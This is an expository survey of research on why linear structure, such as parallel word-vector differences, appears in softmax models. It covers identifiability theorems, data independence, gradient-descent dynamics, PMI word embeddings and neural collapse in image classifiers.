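A softmax model's predictions depend only on dot products, so models with very different vectors can give the same probabilities for every input. If gender is a direction in one of these distribution-equivalent models, must it be a direction in the others?

Marconato and colleagues raise this question because the same linear patterns appear in many models. If models with identical predictions could differ in a linear property, their predictions alone couldn't explain why the property is common.

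Equivalent models that differ only by a change of coordinates and a fixed shift of all the token vectors have the same parallel differences. The remaining question is whether equivalent models can differ in any other way.

### Solving for the matrix

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that under one condition there are none. Let f and g be the vectors of one model and f′ and g′ those of another, both with output dimension d. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every context x, every token y and a pivot token y₀,

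f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

We choose d tokens whose differences from the pivot are linearly independent in both models. These differences become the columns of two square matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations for a context then combine into one:

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

Both matrices are invertible, so

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ

A depends only on the token vectors, so the same matrix converts every context vector.

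To relate the two models' token vectors, we replace f(x) with A f′(x) in the log-odds equation. Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) and g′(y) − g′(y₀) then have the same dot product with every f′(x). If the context vectors f′(x) span all d dimensions, the two are equal, so A⁻ᵀ converts the second model's token differences into the first model's.

In the earlier example with tokens A to D, the differences A − D and B − D were (1, 1) and (0, 2). Suppose an equivalent model has (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead. The coordinates of its context vectors must then be the log-odds of A and B against D. These are 3 and 4 for the context (1, 2), so it becomes (3, 4). In general, a context (a, b) becomes (a + b, 2b).

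Linear probes carry over between the two models, as parallel differences do. A probe with weights w in the first model gives the same score on every text as a probe with weights Aᵀw in the second. The two models therefore allow the same probe accuracy for any property, even one unrelated to the next token.

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a similar theorem for models that give the probability of x given y, where x can be continuous, such as an image. If two such models make equal predictions, their vectors for x are equal up to a matrix and a constant shift. The shift appears because these models normalise over x, as a language model normalises over tokens, so adding the same vector to every x's vector doesn't change the probabilities.

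Restricting the values the vectors can take can remove most of the remaining freedom. For instance, if the vectors for x can take every combination of non-negative values and no others, equivalent models can differ only in the order and scale of their coordinates. Most other matrices would turn some non-negative vectors into vectors with negative entries. Ordinary language models have no such restriction, so their predictions give no reason to treat individual coordinates as meaningful.

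### When the vectors don't fill the space

The proof assumes the diversity condition, which requires the context vectors and the token differences each to span all d dimensions. Checking one of the two models is enough. If that model satisfies the condition, its table of log-odds has rank d, and another model with d dimensions can produce the same table only if it satisfies the condition too.

A model needs at least d + 1 tokens to meet the condition, and language models have far more. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialised token vectors are almost never linearly dependent unless they outnumber the dimensions of the space. But an image classifier with 10 classes and 512 features can't meet it, because the differences between its 10 class vectors span at most nine dimensions.

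Marconato and colleagues show how equal predictions can fail to imply equal linear structure, using three tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of a context vector adds the same amount to all three logits, so it cancels in the softmax. It can therefore be any function of the text without affecting the predictions. They make this coordinate follow a wave, but four texts are enough to show the effect on a probe.

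| Text | Context vector in the first model | Context vector in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| English, text 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| English, text 2 | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| French, text 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| French, text 2 | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |

In the first model, a linear probe can read the language from the first coordinate. In the second, no linear probe can separate the languages, because it would need a positive weight on the first coordinate to classify the first text of each language correctly and a negative weight to classify the second. Yet the two models make identical predictions. So when a probe finds a property in the features of a ten-class image classifier, the classifier's predictions may not guarantee that a probe would find it in another classifier with the same predictions.

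### Effective complexity

To handle such cases, Marconato and colleagues compare only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. This also lets them compare models with different output dimensions.

They define two subspaces. M is the projection of the span of the token differences onto the span of the context vectors, and N is the result of projecting the other way. For example, if all context vectors lie along (1, 0) and all token differences along (1, 1), M is the first line and N is the second. The log-odds depend only on the part of the context vector in M and the part of the token difference in N. The two subspaces always have the same dimension, which is the model's effective complexity.

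Their main theorem is that two models are distribution-equivalent exactly when they have the same effective complexity and these parts of their vectors are related by a pair of invertible linear maps that together preserve the dot products. Outside M and N, the vectors can differ in any way that does not change the log-odds.

Effective complexity is also the rank of the table of log-odds, which makes the theorem easier to understand. A table of rank k can be written as a product of two matrices with inner dimension k, and these matrices are unique up to an invertible k × k matrix. Since the table depends only on the predictions, equivalent models have the same effective complexity. A model with 5,000 dimensions can be equivalent to one with 4,096 only if at most 4,096 of its dimensions affect its predictions.

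### All or none

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models must share. Their main example is relational linearity, which holds when the vector of a context followed by a query is an affine function of the vector of the context alone.

Suppose that appending a query turns f(x) into B f(x) + b in the first model. Under the diversity condition, f = A f′ with A invertible, so appending the same query in the second model turns f′(x) into A⁻¹BA f′(x) + A⁻¹b, which is also an affine function of f′(x). So if appending a query acts as an affine map in one model with d dimensions, it does so in every equivalent model with d dimensions.

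Without the diversity condition, the theorem covers only the parts that affect predictions. The directions used to compare the query's answers must lie in N, and the directions from which the model reads those answers in the original context must lie in M. Suppose the query is "Is the text written in English?" and a linear probe on the vector of the text alone gives the model's own odds of "yes" against "no". If the theorem's conditions hold, every equivalent model also has such a probe.

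The result is weaker for parallel token differences. If two differences are parallel within N, the corresponding differences in the other model are parallel within its version of N, but outside these subspaces the differences can point in any direction. This fits the earlier lemma, since parallelism within N depends only on the log-odds, which equivalent models share.

Marconato and colleagues point out that this leaves unexplained why researchers often see parallel lines when they plot word vectors along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the parts that don't affect predictions were large and irregular, they would dominate such a plot and hide the pattern. So either real models happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or the training algorithm keeps those parts small, but the theorem doesn't show which.

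The theorem also doesn't explain why the first model has parallel differences. If the odds of "queen" against "king" in real text were unrelated to those of "woman" against "man", every perfectly accurate model would lack the parallel, and the theorem would still hold. It explains why models agree, but not why the log-odds are proportional. Marconato and colleagues say explicitly that they address how widespread linear properties are and leave the origin of those properties to others.

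Even equal predictions require strong assumptions when the models are trained separately. If both models matched the true distribution of text exactly, they would be equivalent. But a fixed d may be too small for an exact match, and softmax gives every token a positive probability, even though some continuations never occur. Training may also stop at a poor solution. The theorem assumes that both models use the same vocabulary, though Marconato and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share.

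### Predictions that are almost equal

Real models have similar predictions at best, so it matters whether the theorem holds approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that it doesn't if we measure similarity by KL divergence. The divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their context vectors.

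Their construction reshuffles the token vectors and moves each context vector along with its most likely token. We can do this with the two arrangements of king, queen, woman and man introduced at the start. The first puts king at (1, 0), queen at (0, 1), woman at (−1, 0) and man at (0, −1). The second keeps king at (1, 0) but puts queen at (−1, 0), woman at (0, −1) and man at (0, 1). Gender is a direction only in the first arrangement, where king minus queen equals man minus woman.

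Each model has four contexts, each with a unit vector pointing toward one of the words, and all token vectors are scaled to length ρ. The KL divergence is then the same in all four contexts. The last two columns give the odds of "queen" against "woman" in the context whose vector points toward "king".

| ρ | Probability of the likeliest word | KL divergence | Odds in the first model | Odds in the second model |
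|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 20 : 1 | 1 : 20 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.03 | 148 : 1 | 1 : 148 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 22,000 : 1 | 1 : 22,000 |

As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same word, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. Their disagreement about the unlikely words increases, but it contributes little to the KL divergence, which weights each word by its probability. Linear structure depends on the log-odds of all the words, including the unlikely ones. No linear map can turn one model's context vectors into the other's, because the vectors for king and woman add up to zero in the first model but not in the second.

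When Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average correlation between the two models' context vectors, after the best linear alignment, stayed at or below 0.001.

An important corollary is that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both reach a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations. Image datasets normally have one label per image. In text, a context can in principle have several continuations, but a long context usually occurs only once in the training data, so it has only one recorded continuation.

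### A distance that does work

Nielsen and colleagues then look for a distance between two models' predictions that guarantees similar representations when it is small. For each token, they divide each model's log-probabilities by a number that reflects how much the token's log-odds vary between inputs. They subtract one model's result from the other's and measure how much the difference varies between inputs. The distance takes the largest such value over the tokens and does the same with inputs and tokens exchanged. Two small extra terms make it a proper metric. Rare tokens count as much as common ones, and in the simulation above this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

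If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2dε. Nielsen and colleagues measure dissimilarity after converting the context vectors into lists of log-odds, which removes the arbitrary choice of coordinates. A dissimilarity of 0 means that the lists match up to rotation and scaling. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε below 0.25 for d = 2 and below about 0.0001 for d = 4,096, so the theorem is unlikely to be of much use for a large language model. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and think a tighter one exists.

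Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, using a distance based on differences between logits. They also show that KL divergence bounds this distance if no probability gets too close to zero, but that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice. It is especially weak for language models, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the smallest probability can never exceed 1/32,000.

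This matters in practice for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", often by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions. The student can match those predictions well and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to minimise the logit distance instead had representations closer to a linear transformation of their teachers' and kept more of these concepts.

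### How similar trained models are

The theorems permit dissimilar models but don't establish whether training produces them. Roeder and colleagues tested this in 2020 with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two models' vectors that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if one model's vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, and 0 if they are unrelated.

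The first experiment was designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A network of the same form as the classifiers generated the labels for an 18-class problem with d = 2, so a perfect fit was possible. After about 4,000 training steps, two classifiers trained from different random starting points matched almost exactly, up to a linear map.

A more realistic test used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Given the top part of an image, each network had to pick out the bottom part from a set that also contained parts of other images. A softmax over dot products gave the probabilities. With d = 64, pairs of networks became more similar as training went on. They were also more similar with more training data and with wider layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

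They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The context vectors just before the output layer were much more strongly correlated between models than the vectors at three earlier layers. This fits the theory, which covers only the last layer, but doesn't test it directly. The four models have output dimensions from 768 to 1,600. If each uses all its dimensions, their effective complexities differ, so they can't make identical predictions. Since nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar vectors, the high correlation must be partly due to how the models were trained.

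Roeder and colleagues kept only the 16 to 768 leading principal components of each model, because noise in the remaining dimensions can produce spurious correlations. But the leading components depend on the choice of coordinates, so even two equivalent models could score below 1.

In their 2025 experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found both dissimilar and similar models. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with d = 2, so that the images of each class formed a cluster in the plane. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average correlation between their context vectors was only 0.55.

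This looks like the reshuffling in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is hardly small. The pair shows that equally good classifiers can have different representations, and it leaves open whether classifiers with nearly equal predictions do. The two-dimensional plane also makes reshuffling more consequential. If ten class vectors formed a perfectly symmetric simplex in nine dimensions, every way of exchanging its corners would itself be a linear map. (Nielsen and colleagues have a different construction for models with only d + 1 outputs, so more dimensions don't rule out dissimilar models altogether.)

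In a simpler task, they trained networks to classify points in the plane by their angle, using 20 random initializations per width and keeping the networks that were more than 90% accurate. As the layers grew from 16 to 256 units, the networks' predictions became closer under the new distance and their representations became more similar. This agrees with the effect of width that Roeder and colleagues found and suggests that larger networks tend to reach similar solutions even where the theorems allow different ones.

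## How data and training produce parallel differences

Two things could explain why the log-odds of "queen" against "king" should follow those of "woman" against "man". The training text may have this pattern, or training may produce it.

### Attributes that vary independently

Suppose that in some context the next word is female with probability 0.8 and, independently, royal with probability 0.3. "Queen" then has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, "woman" 0.56, "king" 0.06 and "man" 0.14. The odds of "queen" against "king" and of "woman" against "man" are both 4 to 1, because the royalty factor cancels. Each word's log-probability is the sum of a gender term and a royalty term, so subtracting the log-probability of "king" from that of "queen" leaves only the gender terms.

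If this happens in every context and the model gets the probabilities right, then for every x

f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king) − g(woman) + g(man)) = 0

If the context vectors span all d dimensions, the vector in brackets must be zero, so the two token differences are equal.

The attributes only have to be independent within each context, so they can still be correlated in the language as a whole. Suppose that in a second context the next word is female with probability 0.2 and royal with probability 0.4. The average probabilities over the two contexts are then 0.16 for "queen", 0.19 for "king", 0.34 for "woman" and 0.31 for "man". Royal words are more often male and non-royal words more often female, even though the two attributes are independent within each context.

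### Constant and changing interactions

Suppose "queen" is twice as probable in every context as independence would predict, perhaps because the word is also used for bees and chess pieces. Then the log-odds of "queen" against "king" exceed those of "woman" against "man" by log 2, or about 0.69, in every context. A model with an output bias can add this constant to the bias for "queen" and keep the token differences equal. A model without a bias can use a constant coordinate, as described earlier, but the differences are then no longer exactly parallel. If that coordinate is 5 in every context vector, queen − king and woman − man differ in that coordinate by only 0.69/5, or about 0.14.

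An interaction that changes with the context, as in the earlier story about a queen and her soldiers, disrupts parallel differences more. For the model to represent both that story and contexts in which the two log-odds are equal, the two token differences must have different components along some direction in which the context vectors vary. No bias or change of coordinates can remove this mismatch.

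Trager and colleagues (2024) describe such cases with an interaction decomposition. For the four words, it writes each token vector as the sum of the four vectors' mean, a gender part, a royalty part and an interaction part. The interaction part of "woman" is (woman − man − queen + king)/4, which is zero exactly when the four vectors form a parallelogram. In general, the decomposition has one part for every subset of the attributes, so three attributes give eight parts.

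The main theorem is that two groups of attributes are independent given the others, under the model's probabilities, exactly when certain dot products between parts of the context vectors and parts of the token vectors are zero. When all the attributes belong to the next word, independence requires each relevant interaction part of the token vectors to be orthogonal to every context vector. These parts are therefore zero if the context vectors span the space.

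The converse also holds. If the vectors of the four words form an exact parallelogram, the model must treat gender and royalty as independent among those words in every context, so its predictions will be wrong in the story about the queen and her soldiers. A model with parallel differences is therefore accurate only to the extent that gender and royalty are independent in the text.

Attributes can also have more than two values. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) combine "a blue", "a red" or "a green" with "bike" or "house". If each phrase's vector is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, the six phrase vectors span at most four dimensions. For image–text models, they prove that the vectors are such sums exactly when colour and object are independent given any image, provided the image vectors span the space. "Green house" is a problem because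 it suggests a building for plants. In text embeddings from a separate sentence encoder, the 2024 paper finds the largest interaction parts in pairs with strong contextual meanings of this kind.

Exact independence is a strong assumption for real data, and Trager and colleagues also discuss weaker conditions. One requires only that, for each image, the ranking of the colours be the same for every object. They argue that such a condition may be enough for linear structure to emerge.

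### Contexts that add up

The same reasoning applies to context vectors. Suppose a prompt contains a pronoun and the name of a country. If changing "he" to "she" multiplies the odds between any two tokens by a factor that doesn't depend on the country, the context vector is a pronoun vector plus a country vector. (This requires the token differences to span the space. If they don't, it holds for the part of the context vector that affects predictions.)

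Suppose also that each attribute of the context affects only the matching attribute of the next word. The gender part of the context vector is then orthogonal to the royalty part of the token vectors, so adding it changes the next word's gender without affecting its royalty. This is the condition for a steering vector, so data of this form produce steering vectors as well as parallel token differences.

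Trager and colleagues tested the result by training a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models, to predict a number from two others, all between 1 and 10. They compared three kinds of data:

- When the two inputs were independent given the answer, the vectors for pairs of inputs were roughly additive before training began, and training kept them so.
- When a random permutation of the pairs hid this structure from the individual inputs, the vectors weren't additive at first but became so during training.
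- When the probabilities had no such structure, the vectors started out roughly additive and training destroyed the pattern.

The second and third cases are good evidence that the data matter, since the type of network was the same. The first and third cases show that, before training, a transformer with random weights already tends to produce additive vectors, at least when each attribute has its own token. The theory doesn't cover this tendency, because it assumes a model that already matches the data and leaves out how the model came to match it.

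### Word vectors and co-occurrence

Researchers had worked out a similar explanation for older word vectors. Word2vec, a popular method from 2013, learns a vector for each word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with connecting its geometry in 2014 to the factorisation of a table of pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

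PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window of text, and P(i) is the overall probability of word i. PMI is zero if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance. Factorising the table means finding word vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries.

If the factorisation is exact, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" has a dot product with the vector of any third word χ equal to log [p(χ|king) / p(χ|queen)]. The analogy therefore holds exactly if for every word χ

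p(χ|king) / p(χ|queen) = p(χ|man) / p(χ|woman)

The softmax argument also applies here, with neighbouring words in place of contexts. For instance, if "his" is five times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it must also be five times as likely near "man" as near "woman".

The best-known accounts of analogies get to this point in different ways:

| Account | Starting point | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
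| Arora and others (2016) | Text follows a random walk through a space of meanings | Word vectors spread evenly in all directions |
| Ethayarajh and others (2019) | The PMI table | The ratios match exactly, and the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table |
| Allen and Hospedales (2019) | Paraphrases | A set of words can have the same meaning as a single word |

Each assumption is open to objection. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that if word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the PMI table would have a set of equally strong components. In real text, their strengths vary widely. They also ask how closely the ratios match in practice, how many dimensions the vectors need and why a model learns some analogies before others. Jiang and colleagues object that the work on paraphrases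 relies on a somewhat unrealistic uniformity assumption, but they group several papers together, and the objection may not apply equally to all of them.

The test scores also suggest that the ratios match for some relations and not for others. GloVe did much worse on the larger of the two analogy collections mentioned earlier, which Lee and colleagues identify as BATS, a 2016 benchmark. The lower score would be hard to explain with a theory in which every analogy is exact.

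### Which statistics make analogies work

Korchinski and colleagues describe each word with a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or plural. They assume each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) is a product with one factor per attribute.

Suppose the factor is 1.5 if two words agree on an attribute and 0.5 if they differ. With gender and royalty as the only attributes, the ratios are:

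| | Near "prince" | Near "boy" |
|---|---|---|
| king | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| queen | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| man | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| woman | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Near "prince", the ratio for "king" minus the ratio for "queen" is 1.5, but the ratio for "man" minus the ratio for "woman" is 0.5. After taking logarithms, both differences are log 3, because each male word has three times the ratio of its female counterpart. The same is true near "boy". So vectors fitted to PMI have exact analogies in this model, while vectors fitted to the raw ratios generally don't. Korchinski and colleagues found that PMI vectors also did better than raw-ratio vectors on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard test of 19,544 analogies. The accuracy of the PMI vectors levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

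With n attributes, the PMI table has rank at most n + 1, even though it covers 2ⁿ words. The first few dimensions of the word vectors therefore capture the attributes, starting with the strongest ones. This explains why some analogies appear with fewer dimensions than others.

The model assumes that every combination of attributes has a word, which is clearly false. To check whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the words, and added noise to the table. Dropping the other words removed more than 97% of the table's entries, but the analogies still worked very well with at least 12 dimensions.

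Analogies persist even when the pairs that define them never occur together. Chiang and others found in 2020 that the gender analogy remains after removing every sentence that contains both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". This is easy to understand in the model, where eight attributes give 256 words. Removing a word's co-occurrences with its opposite-gender partner changes only one of its 256 entries, and the other 255 still carry the information about gender. Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from the Wikipedia table, one family of analogies at a time, and accuracy hardly fell.

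They acknowledge that a list of independent yes-or-no properties can't represent everything about real words. "Bank" has several unrelated meanings, and some attributes are organised in hierarchies.

### Circles and curves from the same source

Attributes with more than two values, such as months and years, produce different shapes from yes-or-no attributes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. For example, March and May occur together about as often, relative to chance, as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this pattern translation symmetry.

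They prove that, under this symmetry, the principal components of the word vectors for months are sine and cosine waves around the year. The two largest components form a circle, and smaller, higher-frequency components add ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Vectors measured in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models closely matched these predictions.

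Independent attributes with two values give parallelograms, and a cyclic attribute with translation symmetry gives a circle. This could explain the circle of weekdays, which is evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis. A linear probe can still work on such curves. For example, it can recover the year of a historical event by adding up enough of the waves in the representation, and each extra wave makes the estimate more precise.

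The shape also persisted when Karkada and colleagues removed all sentences in which two months occur together. Many other words are used more in some seasons than in others, so "snow" and "beach" can still place January and July at opposite points in the year.

This theory describes word vectors learned from pairs of words. A language model predicts from whole texts, and its token vectors don't have to factorise a PMI table. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, which makes it plausible that the same statistics shape their vectors. The close match with large models supports this, but the proofs don't extend to them.

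### Hidden concepts behind the next word

Jiang and colleagues return to the softmax model and add a simplified account of how a context leads to a token. They assume m hidden concepts, each either 0 or 1. Every token corresponds to one setting of all the concepts, and different settings give different tokens. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". The probability of each depends only on how the open concepts are distributed given the fixed ones.

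Their first theorem is close to the argument from independence. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the model's log-odds for the female version of a word against the male version are the same for every word, and equal to the overall log-odds of female against male. All the gender differences then have the same dot product with each of those context vectors, so their projections onto the space spanned by the context vectors are equal. The condition holds if the concepts are independent and the model has learned the correct probabilities.

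This theorem is weaker than it looks because it covers only contexts in which the gender odds stay the same. If male and female are equally common overall, the log-odds are zero in all these contexts, and so is the projection of every gender difference. The theorem then gives no direction for gender. It leaves out the contexts that change these odds, such as those that determine the gender. In the earlier argument from independence, each context could make "female" more or less likely by any amount.

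Jiang and colleagues also allow concepts to depend on one another. If gender depends directly on k other concepts, they project the differences onto contexts that leave gender open but fix those k concepts. The projected differences then lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. This space is a line if gender depends on no other concept, and at most a plane if it depends only on royalty. With three such concepts it can have up to eight dimensions, so the result gives little reason to expect a single direction for a concept connected to many others.

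### How gradient descent lines the differences up

When a context settles gender, the word of the wrong gender should have probability zero. Softmax can't produce a zero, so training keeps increasing the log-odds without ever reaching the target. A perfect fit would require infinite log-odds for both word pairs, but the data don't fix the ratio between them, so many arrangements can come arbitrarily close. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, leads to one in which the differences are parallel.

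They simplify the problem to two contexts, one that settles the gender as female and one that settles it as male. Let their context vectors be F and M, and let Δ be a token difference such as queen − king. The loss for this pair is

exp(−Δ·F) + exp(Δ·M)

The loss gets smaller as "queen" beats "king" by more in the female context and "king" beats "queen" by more in the male one. Minimizing it is a two-class classification problem with Δ as the classifier. Soudry and others showed earlier that gradient descent on a loss like this eventually makes Δ point in the max-margin direction. For a given length of Δ, this direction maximizes the correct word's lead in the context where that lead is smaller.

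The pair woman − man has the same two context vectors, so it has the same max-margin direction. The two differences end up parallel even if they initially pointed in different directions.

For example, let F be fixed at (1, 1) and M at (−1, 1). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives the correct word an equal lead in both contexts. If queen − king starts at (0, 2) and woman − man at (0, −1), very small gradient steps move them as follows.

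| First coordinate | queen − king | woman − man | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 1 | (1, 1.10) | (1, −0.42) | 0.33 |
| 3 | (3, 0.18) | (3, −0.06) | 0.997 |

The exponential loss turns the differences because it gives far more weight to the context with the smaller lead. Each step therefore mainly increases that lead, until the two leads are equal. After that, the differences mostly get longer, but more and more slowly. Going from 3 to 6 in the first coordinate takes more than 20 times as long as going from 0 to 3.

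For this mechanism to work, the model must learn both pairs from the same decisive contexts, but gender and royalty need not be independent. If the model learns to distinguish "queen" from "king" in contexts like "Her Majesty the" and "woman" from "man" in contexts like "the young lady, a", it solves a different classification problem for each pair, and the pairs can end up with different directions. Jiang and colleagues give a similar example with three concepts. When the model learns only from contexts that fix the first concept or the first two, the direction for the second concept depends on the value of the first. Training on a wider range of contexts removes this dependence.

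### Why context and token directions may agree

In a real model, the context vectors change during training too. Jiang and colleagues study the simplest case, a loss exp(−u·v) with one context vector u and one token vector v. Each step adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v, so u + v grows without changing direction while u − v shrinks. The cosine between u and v therefore approaches 1, unless they start out pointing in exactly opposite directions.

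They extend this to several token differences and two context vectors. They assume that all of these vectors start out orthogonal, that the token differences have the same length as one another, and that the two context vectors have the same length as each other. The token differences then become parallel to one another and to the difference between the context vectors.

Gradient descent adds embedding and unembedding vectors together at every step, so the coordinates in which a model is trained can affect its geometry. This might explain why Park and colleagues found that the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in Llama 2, although the softmax formula gives no reason to prefer it.

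If each concept's context direction matches its token direction, unrelated concepts should also have orthogonal token directions. When added context determines a concept unrelated to gender, the gender odds don't change, so the change in the context vector is orthogonal to gender's token direction. By assumption, that change points along the unrelated concept's token direction. In simulations with enough dimensions, Jiang and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions even for concepts that weren't independent.

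### Simulations and checks on Llama 2

For the simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of dependent concepts, drawing each concept's conditional probabilities at random between 0.3 and 0.7. They then hid some of the concepts and trained a softmax model to predict the values of all the concepts from the rest. With seven concepts, there were 128 tokens and 2,187 possible contexts, and the model had only seven dimensions to represent them.

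| Concepts | Cosine between token differences | Cosine between context differences | Cosine between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

These are averages over 100, 50 and 10 runs, respectively. The pattern persisted with fewer dimensions, with some contexts and tokens missing, or with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

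The concepts were dependent in random ways, so exact independence can't explain cosines this close to 1. But the data also suit the max-margin argument unusually well, because every concept is either completely settled or still fairly open. Real contexts often make something likely without settling it. After "She is the", "king" is improbable but possible, perhaps in a story about a card game. The target log-odds are then finite, and once a model reaches them, training no longer pushes its vectors to keep growing along the max-margin direction.

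Language models may still be close to the assumed conditions, because most long contexts appear in the data with only one continuation. However, the model has to make that continuation more probable than every other token, not just its counterpart of the other gender. Jiang and colleagues analyse only one part of this larger problem, but they argue that this part has the most influence on the directions, because probabilities near zero require the largest differences between token vectors.

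To check the theory on Llama 2, they took the same sentences in two languages from a collection of translated books and averaged the differences between their context vectors. They compared this average with the token directions for the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used. The average difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned best with the token directions for French to Spanish and related concepts. They report a similar pattern for other language pairs. They also report better alignment for matching than for non-matching contexts in the Winograd Schema, a set of sentence pairs that differ in only one or two words.

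The better alignment of matching concepts is weak evidence for the role of gradient descent, because it follows largely from good predictions and the softmax formula. A context difference has a positive dot product with a token difference whenever moving from the first context to the second raises the log-odds of the second token over the first. A model that continues Spanish text in Spanish and French text in French must meet this condition on average, however it was trained. The size of the cosines would be a better test, since the theorem predicts a value of 1 in the limit. The cosines were lower in Llama 2 than in the simulations, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

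Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the last layer, so it can't justify claims about directions found further inside a model.

### Relations whose words often occur together

If the training text shapes linear structure, relations that it covers well should be more linear than relations it rarely mentions. Merullo and others tested this in 2025 with GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two language models with openly available training data. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and others found linear representations for relations whose two words often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations whose words rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive.

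The king–queen analogy survives without any sentence that contains both words. Gender affects thousands of other words, and these give the model plenty of indirect evidence about how "king" differs from "queen". A model has little evidence about who runs a particular company except text that mentions the company and the person together, so it makes sense that direct co-occurrence matters much more for such facts.

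The comparison doesn't prove that co-occurrence causes the linear structure. Countries and capitals are also more famous than companies and their chief executives, and capitals change much less often than chief executives over the period the training text covers, so a model may simply have learned the capitals better. One could separate these explanations by training models on texts that differ only in how often the two words of a relation occur together.

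## Image classifiers and image–text models

When an image classifier trains for long enough, its class vectors tend towards an arrangement in which every pair of classes is equally far apart. In that arrangement, the step from "cat" to "lion" does not resemble the step from "dog" to "wolf", as it should if the softmax formula by itself produced concept directions.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described this arrangement in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of network on seven standard image collections, with equally many training images in every class. Training continued for 300 or 350 passes through the data, well beyond the point where the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Over 480 runs, they observed four trends:

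- The context vectors of training images from the same class converged on a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles.
- Each class vector became proportional to the mean of its class.
- The network increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean, even for test images.

The number of classes, K, determines the angle between each pair of vectors. Suppose K vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, which must be zero, so c = −1/(K − 1). The cosine is −0.5 for three classes and about −0.11 for ten. The vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, which spans K − 1 dimensions.

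Papyan, Han and Donoho prove that the first two trends, once complete, imply the other two. Their proof does not explain why training with cross-entropy should produce the first two.

### Why one correct label per image leads to a simplex

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) derive the simplex from a simplified model of training. They assume the network can give each input any context vector, and they add a small penalty on the squared lengths of the context and class vectors. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the class vectors approach a regular simplex if each input has one correct label, the classes are balanced and d is large enough.

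The reason is how the loss depends on the correct class's lead over each wrong class, which is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's logit. The cross-entropy for one image is log(1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the wrong classes). Small leads contribute most to this sum, so for a given average lead, the loss is lowest when all the leads are equal.

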